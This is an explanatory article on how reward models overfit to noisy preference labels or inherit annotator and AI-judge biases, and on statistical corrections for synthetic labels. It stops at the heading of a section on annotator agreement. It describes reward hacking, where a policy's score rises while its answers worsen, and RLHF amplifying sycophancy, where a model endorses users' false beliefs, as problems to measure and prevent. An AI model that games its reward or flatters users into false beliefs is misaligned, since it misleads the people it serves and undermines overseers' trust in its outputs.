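# Overfitting and annotator bias in reward models, and whether synthetic preference data helps

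## How a reward model learns from preference labels, and two ways it can go wrong

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which should be higher the more people would like the answer. AI developers use reward models in a stage of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The number stands in for a human judgement, because training requires scores for far more answers than people could read.

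A reward model learns what people like from a limited set of their past choices. It can go wrong by overfitting to accidents in that set, or by accurately learning something in the choices that has little to do with quality. Developers now add a lot of preference data generated by other models, partly because it is cheap. Whether this data helps on prompts the reward model has never seen depends a good deal on which of the two problems the model has.

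### From choices to scores

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a core intuition for why preference data works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. For example, nobody has a formula for a good poem about an optimistic goldfish, but most people shown two such poems can say which they prefer.

Usually, a language model writes two answers to a prompt, and an annotator reads both and marks a preference, often on a scale of five or eight steps from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only its direction. The result is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers and a label showing which answer the annotator preferred. Because the label only compares the two answers, a reward model can still learn from a pair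 in which both are wrong.

To turn choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the chance of preferring answer A over answer B to the difference between their scores r:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. These predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer for a given prompt doesn't change them, and a single score can't be interpreted by itself.

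The reward model is normally an existing language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into one number. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and rises to 2.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points lower. The size of each pair's gradient on the score gap is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong outcome, so badly ranked pairs have the largest gradients. Widening the gap in favor of the chosen answer always lowers the loss a little more, without ever bringing it to zero. A flexible model can therefore keep reducing its training loss long after it has stopped learning anything that generalizes.

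In reinforcement learning, the language model under training (the policy) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Best-of-N sampling leaves the policy alone: it draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. It uses the same logistic loss, with this quantity in place of the score:

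β × log [ policy's probability of the answer / starting model's probability of the answer ]

Here β is a constant that controls how far the policy may move. As Lambert stresses, DPO still learns an implicit reward model, so faulty labels remain a problem even without a separate one.

Of these uses, reinforcement learning is probably the most sensitive to errors in the reward model. Training pushes the policy toward high-scoring answers, and some of the highest scores go to answers that the reward model has overrated. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises while the answers get worse.

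### Accidents, habits and honest disagreement

Suppose an annotator comparing two lasagne recipes clicks the wrong button and rejects the better one, which happens to contain nutmeg. A reward model with billions of weights can overfit to this mistake by learning that nutmeg is bad, which lowers its loss on that pair. A thousand more recipe comparisons would fix this, since nutmeg would appear in the preferred recipes about as often as it should.

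Developers have long guarded against overfitting by training for a single epoch, meaning one pass through the data. Lambert recounts a well-known case of overfitting from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. Annotators ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs that all shared the prompt. When the developers shuffled those pairs into the data as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, so they instead kept all the pairs from one prompt together in a single averaged update. However, of the many reward models that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained in *RewardBench 2*, eight of the eighteen best had gone through the data twice.

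Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg. One answer says seven minutes for a soft yolk. The other says the same under three headings and adds a paragraph on altitude. Tired annotators tend to pick the longer answer because it looks like more work. A reward model that learns to favour length from these labels has fitted them correctly, but it has inherited the annotators' bias. It is using length as a shortcut, which is a feature that correlates with being preferred in the training data but doesn't make the answer better.

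More labels of the same kind don't correct annotators' bias toward long answers. Suppose two answers are equally good, but annotators implicitly score the longer one 0.5 higher. They will then choose it 62% of the time. A hundred labels measure that share to within about five percentage points, and ten thousand to within half a point. More labels therefore bring the estimate closer to 62%, when the right figure is 50%.

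*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) analyses a simplified setting with a finite set of answers and a fixed mix of comparisons. It shows that as the number of labels grows, the scores that minimise the loss converge on the scores that generated the labels. It also proves that with a finite, lopsided sample, the fitted scores can be very far from them. The convergence theorem assumes that the scores that generated the labels are the true ones. If annotators choose by quality plus a taste for length, the fitted scores converge on the sum of the two.

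Annotators can also differ without anyone making a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words. The other, at 53 words, says roughly that it depends on the person. Annotators split over which is better, and it is hard to call either side wrong.

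Such splits are common. Zhang and colleagues examined the individual votes in two human-labelled datasets and found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They sorted samples of the divided pairs by cause, allowing several causes per pair. Different preferences about length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the answers, such as invented facts, contributed in 14% and 24%.

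More labels help show how people divide, but a single score can't record that division. A score gap of 0.4 in A's favor predicts a 60% preference for A, whether everyone slightly prefers A or 60% love it and the rest strongly dislike it. Majority voting loses even more information, because a three-to-two vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. The Bradley-Terry reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained were about as decisive on divided pairs as on agreed ones, even when trained on every individual vote.

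Separating bias from disagreement partly requires deciding whom the model should serve. If annotators like long answers, that is a bias when users don't share the preference, but not when they do. The labels alone can't show which is the case.

### What synthetic preference data can add

Synthetic preference data consists of preference pairs, beyond those human annotators judged, in which a model produced the answers, the label or both. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from a leading language model costs under a cent. Developers can therefore afford many more labels, which might well reduce overfitting. The effect on inherited bias depends on where the information in the labels comes from, which varies with how developers make them.

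An AI label comes from a language model acting as a judge. Developers give the model the prompt, both answers and some instructions, and it picks the better answer. The label reflects what the model learned in training and what the instructions add. In Constitutional AI, an early large-scale use of this method by Anthropic, the instructions include a written principle, and the judge picks the answer that fits it better. An AI label can therefore add information that the human labels lack, such as whether a proof is sound, but it can also add the judge's own biases.

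A pseudo-label comes from a reward model trained on earlier labels, which scores pairs that nobody has judged. In discriminator-guided DPO, a variant that Lambert describes, a reward model labels new answers while the policy trains. Zhu and colleagues apply a related idea to the original pairs, gradually replacing each yes-or-no label with the reward model's own estimated probability, so that a single odd label has less influence. Pseudo-labels add no new evidence about what people want. They can extend existing evidence to more answers and smooth out random labelling errors, but a reward model that has learned to score padding highly will keep labelling padded answers as winners.

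With a label by construction, nobody has to judge the pair, because someone deliberately made one answer better or worse. Lambert illustrates this with another goldfish poem, where the prompt asks for every sentence to start with the letter g. The winning answer comes from a model that received that instruction, and the losing answer from the same model without it. For the letter g, the resulting label is almost certainly right. Other constructions are less certain. The open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 used winning answers from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and losing ones from a much smaller model in the same family, with 0.6 billion weights, on the assumption that the large one generally writes better. Constructed pairs can also differ in ways nobody intended. Lambert remarks that the goldfish poem without the constraint was also the weaker poem, so a reward model could learn to predict the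 label without using the letter g.

As a rule of thumb, Lambert calls human preference data high in noise and low in bias, and synthetic preference data the reverse. If that is right, switching to AI labels would reduce overfitting somewhat but introduce some inherited bias. Human data can still contain some bias, as the egg-timing annotators show.

Synthetic datasets also tend to change several things at once, which makes it hard to tell why one of them helped. New prompts cover more subjects, so fewer later questions fall outside the reward model's training data. New answers to old prompts expose the model to other ways of writing. They should matter most when they are on-policy, meaning sampled from the policy that the reward model will help train, because those are the answers it will have to score. New labels on existing pairs add no new subjects or ways of writing. Extra votes from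 the same pool of annotators average out misclicks, while votes from a different source replace one set of systematic errors with another. An experiment that adds 50,000 AI-labelled pairs and reports better accuracy has usually changed the prompts, answers and labels together. Without a comparison that holds the prompts and answers fixed, the gain may not come from the AI labels at all.

### Measuring whether a reward model generalises

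The easiest test is held-out accuracy, which is how often the reward model picks the labelled winner in preference pairs set aside before training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) sets out the usual formula, which gives one point for each pair in which the chosen answer scores higher and half a point for a tie, then averages over all pairs. Guessing scores 50%. When the held-out pairs come from the same dataset as the training pairs, this test detects overfitting well but inherited bias very poorly, because the same annotators labelled both sets and a reward model that has learned their preference for headings scores higher for it. Honest disagreement between annotators also limits how high the score can go, and a model at 70% may be close to that limit or far below it.

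Testing out-of-distribution, on pairs with different prompts, annotators or answering models, gives less inflated scores. *RMGAP* (2026) does this by starting from four answers in different styles and writing a separate prompt to suit each one. For example, one prompt calls for a terse legal definition of armed robbery and another for a chatty explanation for teenagers. Paraphrases bring the total to twelve prompts per set of answers. A reward model that always favours the same style will do badly. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a strong open reward model, averages 70% on pairwise comparisons, where chance is 50%. A low score on new annotators is harder to interpret, because the reward model may have learned the first group's errors or the second group may simply have different tastes.

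RewardBench was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. For its successor, RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues collected 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. They paired most prompts with one right answer and three wrong ones, which lowers chance accuracy to 25%. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original. Scores on the two versions also agreed less well for other developers' reward models than for the team's own. Malik and colleagues read this as a possible sign that developers had been tuning to the old test. Rankings can also differ between benchmarks. Skywork's Llama-based 8B model beats its Qwen-based one by 84.1 to 78.4 on RewardBench 2 but loses to it by 68.0 to 70.0 on *RMGAP*.

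Accuracy of any kind also doesn't measure the reasons behind a choice. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, studied reward models that write out a justification before choosing. In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation, and the model correctly prefers the kind answer over the clinical one, but its stated reason is that the kind answer has a bulleted list. A benchmark counts that choice as correct, but a policy trained with this reward model may learn to write bulleted lists.

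Lai and colleagues then compared two such models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose scores differ by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with a justification that missed the real reason, against 40% for Qwen3-14B, as judged by another language model, Gemini 3 Pro. A policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained against RRM-32B collapsed. The benchmark scores did not predict this difference, and with only two models compared, the faulty justifications may not fully explain it.

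Measuring best-of-N quality comes closer to actual use. The reward model chooses among N sampled answers, and the tester measures how good its choices are. Across 113 reward models choosing among 16 answers, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and best-of-N performance. However, all 16 answers come from an unchanged policy, so the test doesn't search for the reward model's blind spots the way reinforcement learning does.

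Most developers care most about the quality of the trained policy, but benchmark scores predict it poorly. When Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies of about the same quality. Results dropped sharply when the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy's or trained on a different set of prompts, and this was true of some of the top scorers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which presents a method for generating preference data, reports a similar problem with pseudo-labels. The Llama-based Skywork model outscored the researchers' AI judge on RewardBench 2, but its labels made the fine-tuned models significantly worse, so they went back to the judge.

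*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers part of an explanation. In its analysis, an answer generally gains probability during training only if its score beats the policy's current average and the policy already produces it reasonably often. Overrating an answer that fails either condition does little harm. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help, because it keeps the policy from settling on that answer. Accuracy counts all these errors equally. The researchers trained four policies against 13 reward models, and the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A version of accuracy that excludes the harmless errors usually correlated better with improvement, but that correlation did not exceed 0.4 either. The main experiments used another reward model's score as the "true" quality,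 although the pattern was similar when a GPT model judged the policies.

Judging a reward model by the quality of the policy it produces also has drawbacks. Each reward model needs a full policy training run, and the outcome also depends on the starting policy, the optimiser and its settings. The finished policy then needs a grader. If the grader is a language model with the same bias towards longer answers as the labels, a policy that has learned to pad its answers will look like an improvement.

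## What statistical theory predicts about overfitting, bias and synthetic labels

A mathematical model of preference learning specifies the true scores, so we can compare the fitted scores with them without needing a grader. But such models are simplified. Several of the results below treat a reward model as a table with one freely adjustable score per answer, whereas a real reward model computes all its scores from shared weights. The results still help to distinguish errors that extra labels can remove from those they can't.

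### One vote on a rare pair

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the right score gap is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. A developer collects one vote on this pair, and it goes to A. The training loss on the pair is 0.51 at a gap of 0.405 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the best fit to this single vote is an infinite gap.

New voters would still pick B 40% of the time, so the expected loss on them is

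0.6 × log(1 + e^(−gap)) + 0.4 × log(1 + e^(gap))

The expected loss is 0.673 at the true gap, its minimum. At a gap of 5 it is about 2.01, far worse than the 0.693 of a reward model that gives every answer the same score. Each further point of gap adds about 0.4. If the single vote had gone to B, the gap would have kept growing in the wrong direction, and the expected loss at −5 would be about 3.01.

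Zhu and colleagues prove this for a case where one answer is rarely compared. There are three answers; the first has a true score of 1 and the other two have 0. Out of n comparisons, nearly all are between the first answer and the second, and on average only one is between the first and the third. For n above 500, the chance that the third answer appears in exactly one comparison is at least 36%. The chance that it wins that comparison, despite being worse, is about 27%. So with a probability of at least 9%, the fit gives the third answer an infinitely high score. The expected loss on new votes then exceeds any finite limit, and a policy that maximises the score picks the wrong answer. Extra votes on the first two answers don't help, because the theorem holds for every n above 500 as long as the third answer stays that rare.

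The nine percent figure comes from an example with three answers. Real preference data contains far more, and many pairs get only one vote. If ten rare answers are each compared once with an answer that should win 73% of the time, the chance that at least one rare answer wins is 96%.

The theorem applies to scores that a developer fits until the loss stops falling. Zhu and colleagues also analyze a single gradient step from equal scores, after which each answer's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. Suppose the first answer beats the second by 731 votes to 269 and loses its only comparison with the third. The three scores are then in the proportion 461, −462 and 1. The first answer ranks first by a wide margin because stopping early limits the effect of the stray vote against it, which partly explains why training for one epoch works as well as it does. However, the scores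 are still wrong. The second answer is far below the third, although the two are equally good, because after one step the scores mostly reflect how often each answer was compared.

### Replacing votes with predictions

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose, iterative data smoothing, trains for longer but lets the labels move. Every label starts as 1 or 0, depending on which answer won. After each pass through the data, the method updates it:

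new label = (1 − m) × old label + m × σ(current score gap)

Here m is a constant between 0 and 1, and the next pass trains on the new labels. If the vote has barely moved the scores for the pair with one vote, the predicted probability is still about 0.5. With m at 0.7, the value the researchers used for language models, the label drops from 1 to 0.65, then to 0.55 and 0.51. As the label approaches the model's prediction, training does less to push the two scores far apart. On a pair with a thousand votes, the scores should move much faster than the labels, so the scores settle near the observed share of wins before the labels change much.

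This requires the labels to change more slowly than the scores of common pairs but faster than the scores of rare ones. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the procedure runs until nothing changes, all the scores become equal and the reward model loses everything it learned. They also describe a variant that can converge to the true scores, but in preliminary experiments it did worse and overfitted.

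The original version did well in their tests. In a simulation with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 answers, the expected loss eventually rose under ordinary training, but under smoothing it fell and then levelled off. For a test with language models, the researchers took prompts and answers from HH, Anthropic's dataset of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. They scored the answers with a reward model of 6 billion weights, treated those scores as the truth, and drew random votes from them using the Bradley-Terry formula. They then trained smaller reward models, with 125 million to 3 billion weights, on the votes. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the test loss under smoothing kept falling.

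The policies trained with the two reward models also differed. With the ordinary reward model, the policy's true score began to fall within a few thousand steps, while with the smoothed one it kept rising. On a second dataset, of Reddit post summaries, ordinary training lost almost no test accuracy, but the policies still differed significantly. This fits the weak link that other researchers have found between accuracy and policy quality.

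The votes in the language-model experiment were random draws around known scores, so they contained plenty of noise but no annotator bias. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias may contribute to the same problems. Smoothing is unlikely to help with bias, because smoothed labels pass on the reward model's biases, as other pseudo-labels do.

Collecting more votes on rarely compared pairs is a more direct fix. If a hundred people voted on the pair from the start of this section, the fitted gap would typically land within about 0.2 of the true value of 0.405. Cheap AI labels can supply the extra votes, provided the AI judge's choices split in roughly the same proportions as people's.

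### The same votes from biased annotators

Now suppose that A and B are equally good but A is longer, and annotators pick the longer answer 60% of the time. The expected loss has the same formula as before, so it is again lowest where σ(gap) = 0.6, at a gap of 0.405. But the correct gap is now 0.

With unlimited labels, the learned gap therefore converges to 0.405. The biased reward model even scores better on a held-out test labelled by the same annotators, with an expected loss of 0.673, compared with 0.693 for a model with the correct gap of 0.

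Reinforcement learning amplifies the score gap of 0.405, so the annotators' mild preference for length can become a nearly fixed habit in the policy. When training penalises drift from the starting model, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(k × score), then rescales the results to add up to 1. The constant k measures the strength of optimisation and grows as the penalty weakens. Each unit of k multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 1.5. A policy that started out writing the longer answer half the time will write it 60% of the time at k = 1, 88% at k = 5 and 98% at k = 10.

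### When optimisation amplifies a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the general condition for this kind of growth. Their subject is sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed. Take a prompt containing such a belief, and let p be the chance that the starting policy agrees with it. Let M₁ be the average of e^(k × score) over the agreeing answers and M₀ the same average over the answers that correct the user. The chance of agreeing then changes by

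p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / [p M₁ + (1 − p) M₀]

The denominator is always positive, so agreement increases exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero for a policy that almost always corrects the user, which leaves little for optimisation to amplify. When optimisation is weak, the condition M₁ > M₀ reduces to the agreeing answers having the higher average score.

That difference in scores can be traced back to the labels. Only pairs with one agreeing and one correcting answer show how annotators trade the two off. For each such pair, the log-odds that annotators pick the agreeing answer are 0.405 if 60% prefer it and −0.405 if 40% do. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average of these log-odds equals the difference in average score if the annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and labels are unlimited. Under weak optimisation, a bias in the labels therefore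 makes the policy more sycophantic if the average log-odds favour agreement.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose 90% of them are mild flattery and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% give dangerous advice and win only 2% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall. But their average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−3.89), or about −0.02, so very weak optimisation slightly reduces agreement. Stronger optimisation suppresses the dangerous answers and then favours flattery over corrections. If the policy began by agreeing half the time, it agrees 57% of the time at k = 1.

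Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which a few corrections with very high scores eventually outweigh many mildly favoured agreeing answers. The average log-odds are therefore a guide to early training but may be misleading later.

Real annotators don't follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but Shapira and colleagues show that the result still holds if the bias is large enough relative to the misfit. For example, if all the relevant preferences lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted probabilities are off by two percentage points on average, average log-odds above 0.22 guarantee that agreeing answers score higher. On a single pair, log-odds of 0.22 mean a preference of about 55.5%.

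To see how often the condition holds in practice, the researchers added a user's mistaken suggestion or an "Are you sure?" to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As predicted, sycophancy under best-of-N sampling rose with N on those prompts and fell on the others.

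These experiments start from finished reward models, so they support the link between scores and behaviour much better than the link between labels and scores. Support for the link between labels and scores comes from the proof, which assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can fit any pattern of scores. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop the increase, but leave it to others to test. Applying the penalty would require a reliable way to detect agreement during training.

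The derivation applies to both human and AI annotators. An AI judge that favoured agreement by the same margin as human annotators would produce the same policy, and one that favoured it less would produce a less sycophantic policy. Lambert's rule of thumb that synthetic labels have higher bias is only an average, as judges differ even in the direction of their preferences. Of five models tested in *Judging the Judges* (2026), three favoured longer answers, one favoured shorter ones and one was roughly neutral. A developer who wants to use AI labels needs to know how far a particular judge departs from people, and can measure this with a small set of human labels.

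### Subtracting the judge's bias

Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 pairs that each contain a longer and a shorter answer, and picks the longer one in 70% of them. People label another 500 such pairs and pick the longer one in 55%. The simplest way to use both sets is to pool them, so that the longer answer wins 7,275 of 10,500 comparisons, or 69.3%. The human labels barely change the result because there are twenty times as many AI labels. A reward model trained on the pool would learn a reward gap of about 0.81 in favour of the longer answer, while the human labels alone would give a gap of 0.20.

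Alternatively, the judge can also label the 500 pairs that people labeled. Suppose it picks the longer answer in 70% of those too, 15 points more often than the people did. That difference estimates the judge's bias, and subtracting it from the 70% measured on the large set gives 55%.

In this example the 10,000 AI labels leave the estimate at the human figure, but they would correct it if the small sample happened to be slightly unusual. Suppose the judge had picked the longer answer in 72% of the 500 pairs instead of 70%. The 500 would then probably contain a few more strong long answers than the large set does, and the human figure of 55% would be a little too high for pairs in general. The measured bias would be 17 points, and the corrected estimate would be 53%.

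How well this works depends on how often the judge and the people disagree on individual pairs. Suppose they disagree on 25% of the 500. To produce a net difference of 15 points, the judge must pick the longer answer against the people's choice in 20% of pairs and the shorter one in 5%. Count each disagreement as +1 or −1 and each agreement as 0. The variance of these differences is 0.25 − 0.15² = 0.2275, and the standard error of the corrected estimate is

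√(0.70 × 0.30 / 10,000 + 0.2275 / 500) ≈ 0.0218

The 500 human labels alone have a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 500), or 0.0222. The 10,000 AI labels therefore add about as much precision as 20 more human labels would. The table shows the same calculation for other rates of disagreement, with the two overall percentages held at 70% and 55%.

| Pairs on which judge and people disagree | Standard error after correction | Human labels that would give the same precision alone |
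|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.0166 | 897 |
| 20% | 0.0194 | 658 |
| 25% | 0.0218 | 520 |
| 30% | 0.0240 | 430 |
| 35% | 0.0260 | 366 |

Above about 26% disagreement, the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the 500 human labels alone. A developer can improve it by giving the judge's labels less weight. At 25% disagreement, a weight of about one half reduces the standard error to 0.0194, equivalent to using about 660 human labels. Even with unlimited AI labels from this judge, the estimate would be no more precise than one from about 671 human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly finds that a related correction for evaluating models beats human-only evaluation only for some combinations of judge accuracy and true preference rate.

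### From a percentage to a training loss

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply this subtraction to the loss that trains a model. It is an old idea in survey statistics, and statisticians often call the difference between a prediction and the real observation a residual, hence "residual correction". The derivation starts from an identity that holds for any policy or reward model:

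average loss with human labels = average loss with AI labels − average of (loss with AI label − loss with human label)

The developer can estimate the first term on the right from the large AI-labelled set. The second term requires pairs with both kinds of label, so the developer has the judge label the small human-labelled set too and estimates the term from that. Subtracting the second estimate from the first gives the corrected loss. Xia and colleagues use this loss with DPO, but the algebra is the same for a Bradley-Terry reward model.

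The logistic loss makes the correction simple. If the label is 1 when the first answer won and 0 when it lost, the loss on a pair is log(1 + e^gap) − label × gap. When the judge and the person agree, the two losses cancel and the pair contributes nothing to the correction. When they disagree, the losses differ by the gap or its negative. Fitting a single gap to the worked example gives σ(gap) = 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.55, the same answer as before.

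So far, the human-labelled pairs and the AI-labelled pairs have come from the same source. Usually they don't, because a developer may have old human labels on answers from another model and want AI labels on answers from the current policy. The judge's bias can differ between the two sets of pairs. Suppose the judge overrates the longer answer by 25 points when both answers contain bullet points and by 5 points when neither does. If the human-labelled dataset has equal numbers of each kind of pair, the measured bias is 15 points. If both answers contain bullet points in 90% of the policy's pairs, and neither does in the rest, the average bias in the AI labels is 23 points.

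Xia and colleagues therefore weight each human-labelled pair by how much more likely the policy's source is to produce it:

w = [P_AI(answer 1) / P_human(answer 1)] × [P_AI(answer 2) / P_human(answer 2)]

P_AI is the probability of the answer under the model that wrote the AI-labelled pairs, and P_human is its probability under the source of the human-labelled pairs. If a kind of pair makes up a share P of the human data and a share Q of the policy's data, it gets a weight of Q/P, so its weighted share is P × Q/P = Q. In the example, pairs with bullet points get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and the others get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted bias is 0.5 × 1.8 × 25 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 5 = 23 points, which matches the bias on the policy's data. When the probabilities are unknown, a classifier trained to distinguish the two sources can estimate the ratio.

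Xia and colleagues then bound how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one available. Under the stronger of their two sets of conditions, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

√(v/N) + √(v × d/n) + √d × (error in the weights)

where N is the number of AI labels, n the number of human labels, d the rate of disagreement and v a measure of how flexible the model is. More AI labels reduce only the first term. In the second, halving the disagreement is worth as much as doubling the number of human labels. Bounds like this leave out constant factors, which can matter a lot. At 25% disagreement, √d suggests that the judge halves the error due to limited human labels, whereas in the worked example it reduced the standard error by only 2%.

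The correction also brings back a form of overfitting. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, show that a closely related loss amounts to ordinary training with altered labels. If a quarter of the pairs have human labels, the correction is multiplied by four on those pairs. Where the judge chose 0 and the person chose 1, the altered label is 4, and in the opposite case it is −3. No probability can match a label of 4, so a flexible model can keep lowering its loss by widening the score gap on that pair, much as it can with a single vote. The theorems in both papers rule this out by assuming that scores stay within fixed limits. In practice, a developer would have to limit the gap through short training, a drift penalty or smaller weights.

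### Experiments with corrected labels

Xia and colleagues tested the method on three tasks and gave the AI judge a different bias in each. When the task was completing film reviews in a positive tone, the judge favoured whichever answer came first if two were close. It favoured longer summaries when the task was summarising Reddit posts, and in dialogue it favoured answers it was likely to write itself. By default, 20% of the pairs had reliable target labels. The table gives each DPO-trained policy's win rate against the starting model for reviews and against answers from the dataset for the other two tasks.

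| Task | Judge's agreement with target labels | Target and AI labels mixed | With correction | Target labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 63.0% | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 63.1% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 67.1% | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed about 30% to 55% of the gap to a policy trained only on target labels. On summaries it helped at every share of target labels from 5% to 30%. Reweighting for the different answer sources raised the win rate on summaries only from 74.0% to 74.6%, which is within the margin of error. Xia and colleagues also tried a second method, which estimates preference rates directly and doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, but its results were less consistent. On summaries it beat its uncorrected counterpart when judged by one language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, but was slightly behind, with 67.0% against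 67.7%, when judged by another, GPT-6 Luna.

In these experiments, the target labels came from a sentiment classifier for the reviews and Claude Haiku 5.5 for the other tasks, not from people judging the pairs for the study. The same models also graded the results in the table. The gains for corrected DPO remained when GPT-6 Luna graded the results, at 74.1% against 71.9% on summaries and 55.4% against 53.8% in dialogue, although the dialogue difference is within the margin of error.

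A bigger gap in the evidence is that the main comparisons don't include a policy trained only on the 20% of target labels. The judges disagreed with the target on 33% to 37% of pairs, and at such rates the AI labels in the worked example did more harm than good. The results show that correcting a biased judge's labels is better than using them uncorrected, but not whether leaving them out would have been better than either.

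Pham and colleagues made that comparison with real human labels, but for models that generate images. They took 5,000 pairs of images, kept the human labels on 1,250 and had a vision-language model label the other 3,750. They graded the trained image generators with PickScore, an automatic measure of human preference. For the smaller generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 1,250 human labels alone gave a score of 21.76. Adding the AI labels lowered the score to 21.71, while correcting those labels raised it to 21.91, about the same as the 21.88 from 5,000 human labels. Results for the larger generator were similar, except that adding the uncorrected AI labels helped slightly.

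The correction mattered less on a second dataset, where the AI labels matched the human ones 93% of the time instead of 83%. In a blind test, excluding ties, human raters preferred the corrected model to the uncorrected mixture in 54% of comparisons. They preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to the corrected one by the same margin.

Bad AI labels could still hurt performance. When Pham and colleagues flipped AI labels at random until only half were right, the corrected model scored 21.65, below the 21.76 from human labels alone. The variance calculation would suggest this result, since such labels add noise and no information. But the correction worked nearly as well with CLIP, a weak image-and-text model, as with the best labeller. That is harder to explain, because CLIP's labels also matched people's only half the time.

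### What the correction takes for granted

The correction assumes that the judge did not learn from the human labels used to measure its bias. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on the 500 human-labelled pairs and uses it to pseudo-label the other 10,000. If the model has memorised the 500, it will agree with nearly all of those labels, and its measured bias will be close to zero, however wrong it is on other pairs. Pham and colleagues saw signs of this when the image generator supplied its own pseudo-labels. In that case, the correction raised the score only from 21.79 to 21.84, the smallest gain among the models they used as labellers. Correcting pseudo-labels therefore requires some human labels that the pseudo-labelling model has never seen.

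The human-labelled pairs also have to cover the kinds of answer the policy writes. Reweighting cannot make up for a kind that never appears in the human data, and one that appears only a few times gets such a large weight that a single misclick can swing the estimate. Xia and colleagues' reweighting deals only with differences in the answers and assumes that both sets draw on the same range of prompts, so human labels on cookery questions would not correct a judge's bias on legal ones.

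Above all, residual correction assumes that the human labels are the right target. If the longer and shorter answers in the worked example were equally good, the longer one should be picked 50% of the time. The correction lowers the judge's 70% only to 55%, because the annotators are themselves biased by five points. If the judge picked the longer answer 52% of the time and the annotators picked it 60% of the time, the correction would make the estimate worse by raising it from 52% to 60%.

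Removing a suspected bias without consulting human labels is risky. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tests adjusting a judge's rankings for length. On SummEval, a set of summaries with human quality ratings, length had a correlation of 0.79 with the ratings, and the adjustment made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. The adjustment helped on another benchmark, LLMBar, where the human labels didn't match the judge's preference for length.

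Even careful, unbiased annotators may not provide the right target. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses people who compare answers with limited attention. It argues that the fitted scores are a compressed version of what these people would think on reflection, shaped partly by which pairs they saw. In one of its examples with three answers, people would judge A the best if they thought it over, but the Bradley-Terry fit to their quick comparisons ranks B above A, and residual correction would reproduce that ranking.

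## Audits of human preference labels

Residual correction uses human labels as the standard for judging AI labels, and most tests of reward models also use human labels as the standard. Several research groups have checked the quality of human labels, for instance by asking people to label the same pairs twice or by comparing ordinary annotators with experts. They found a lot of random error, but also biases that many annotators share.

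### How often annotators agree

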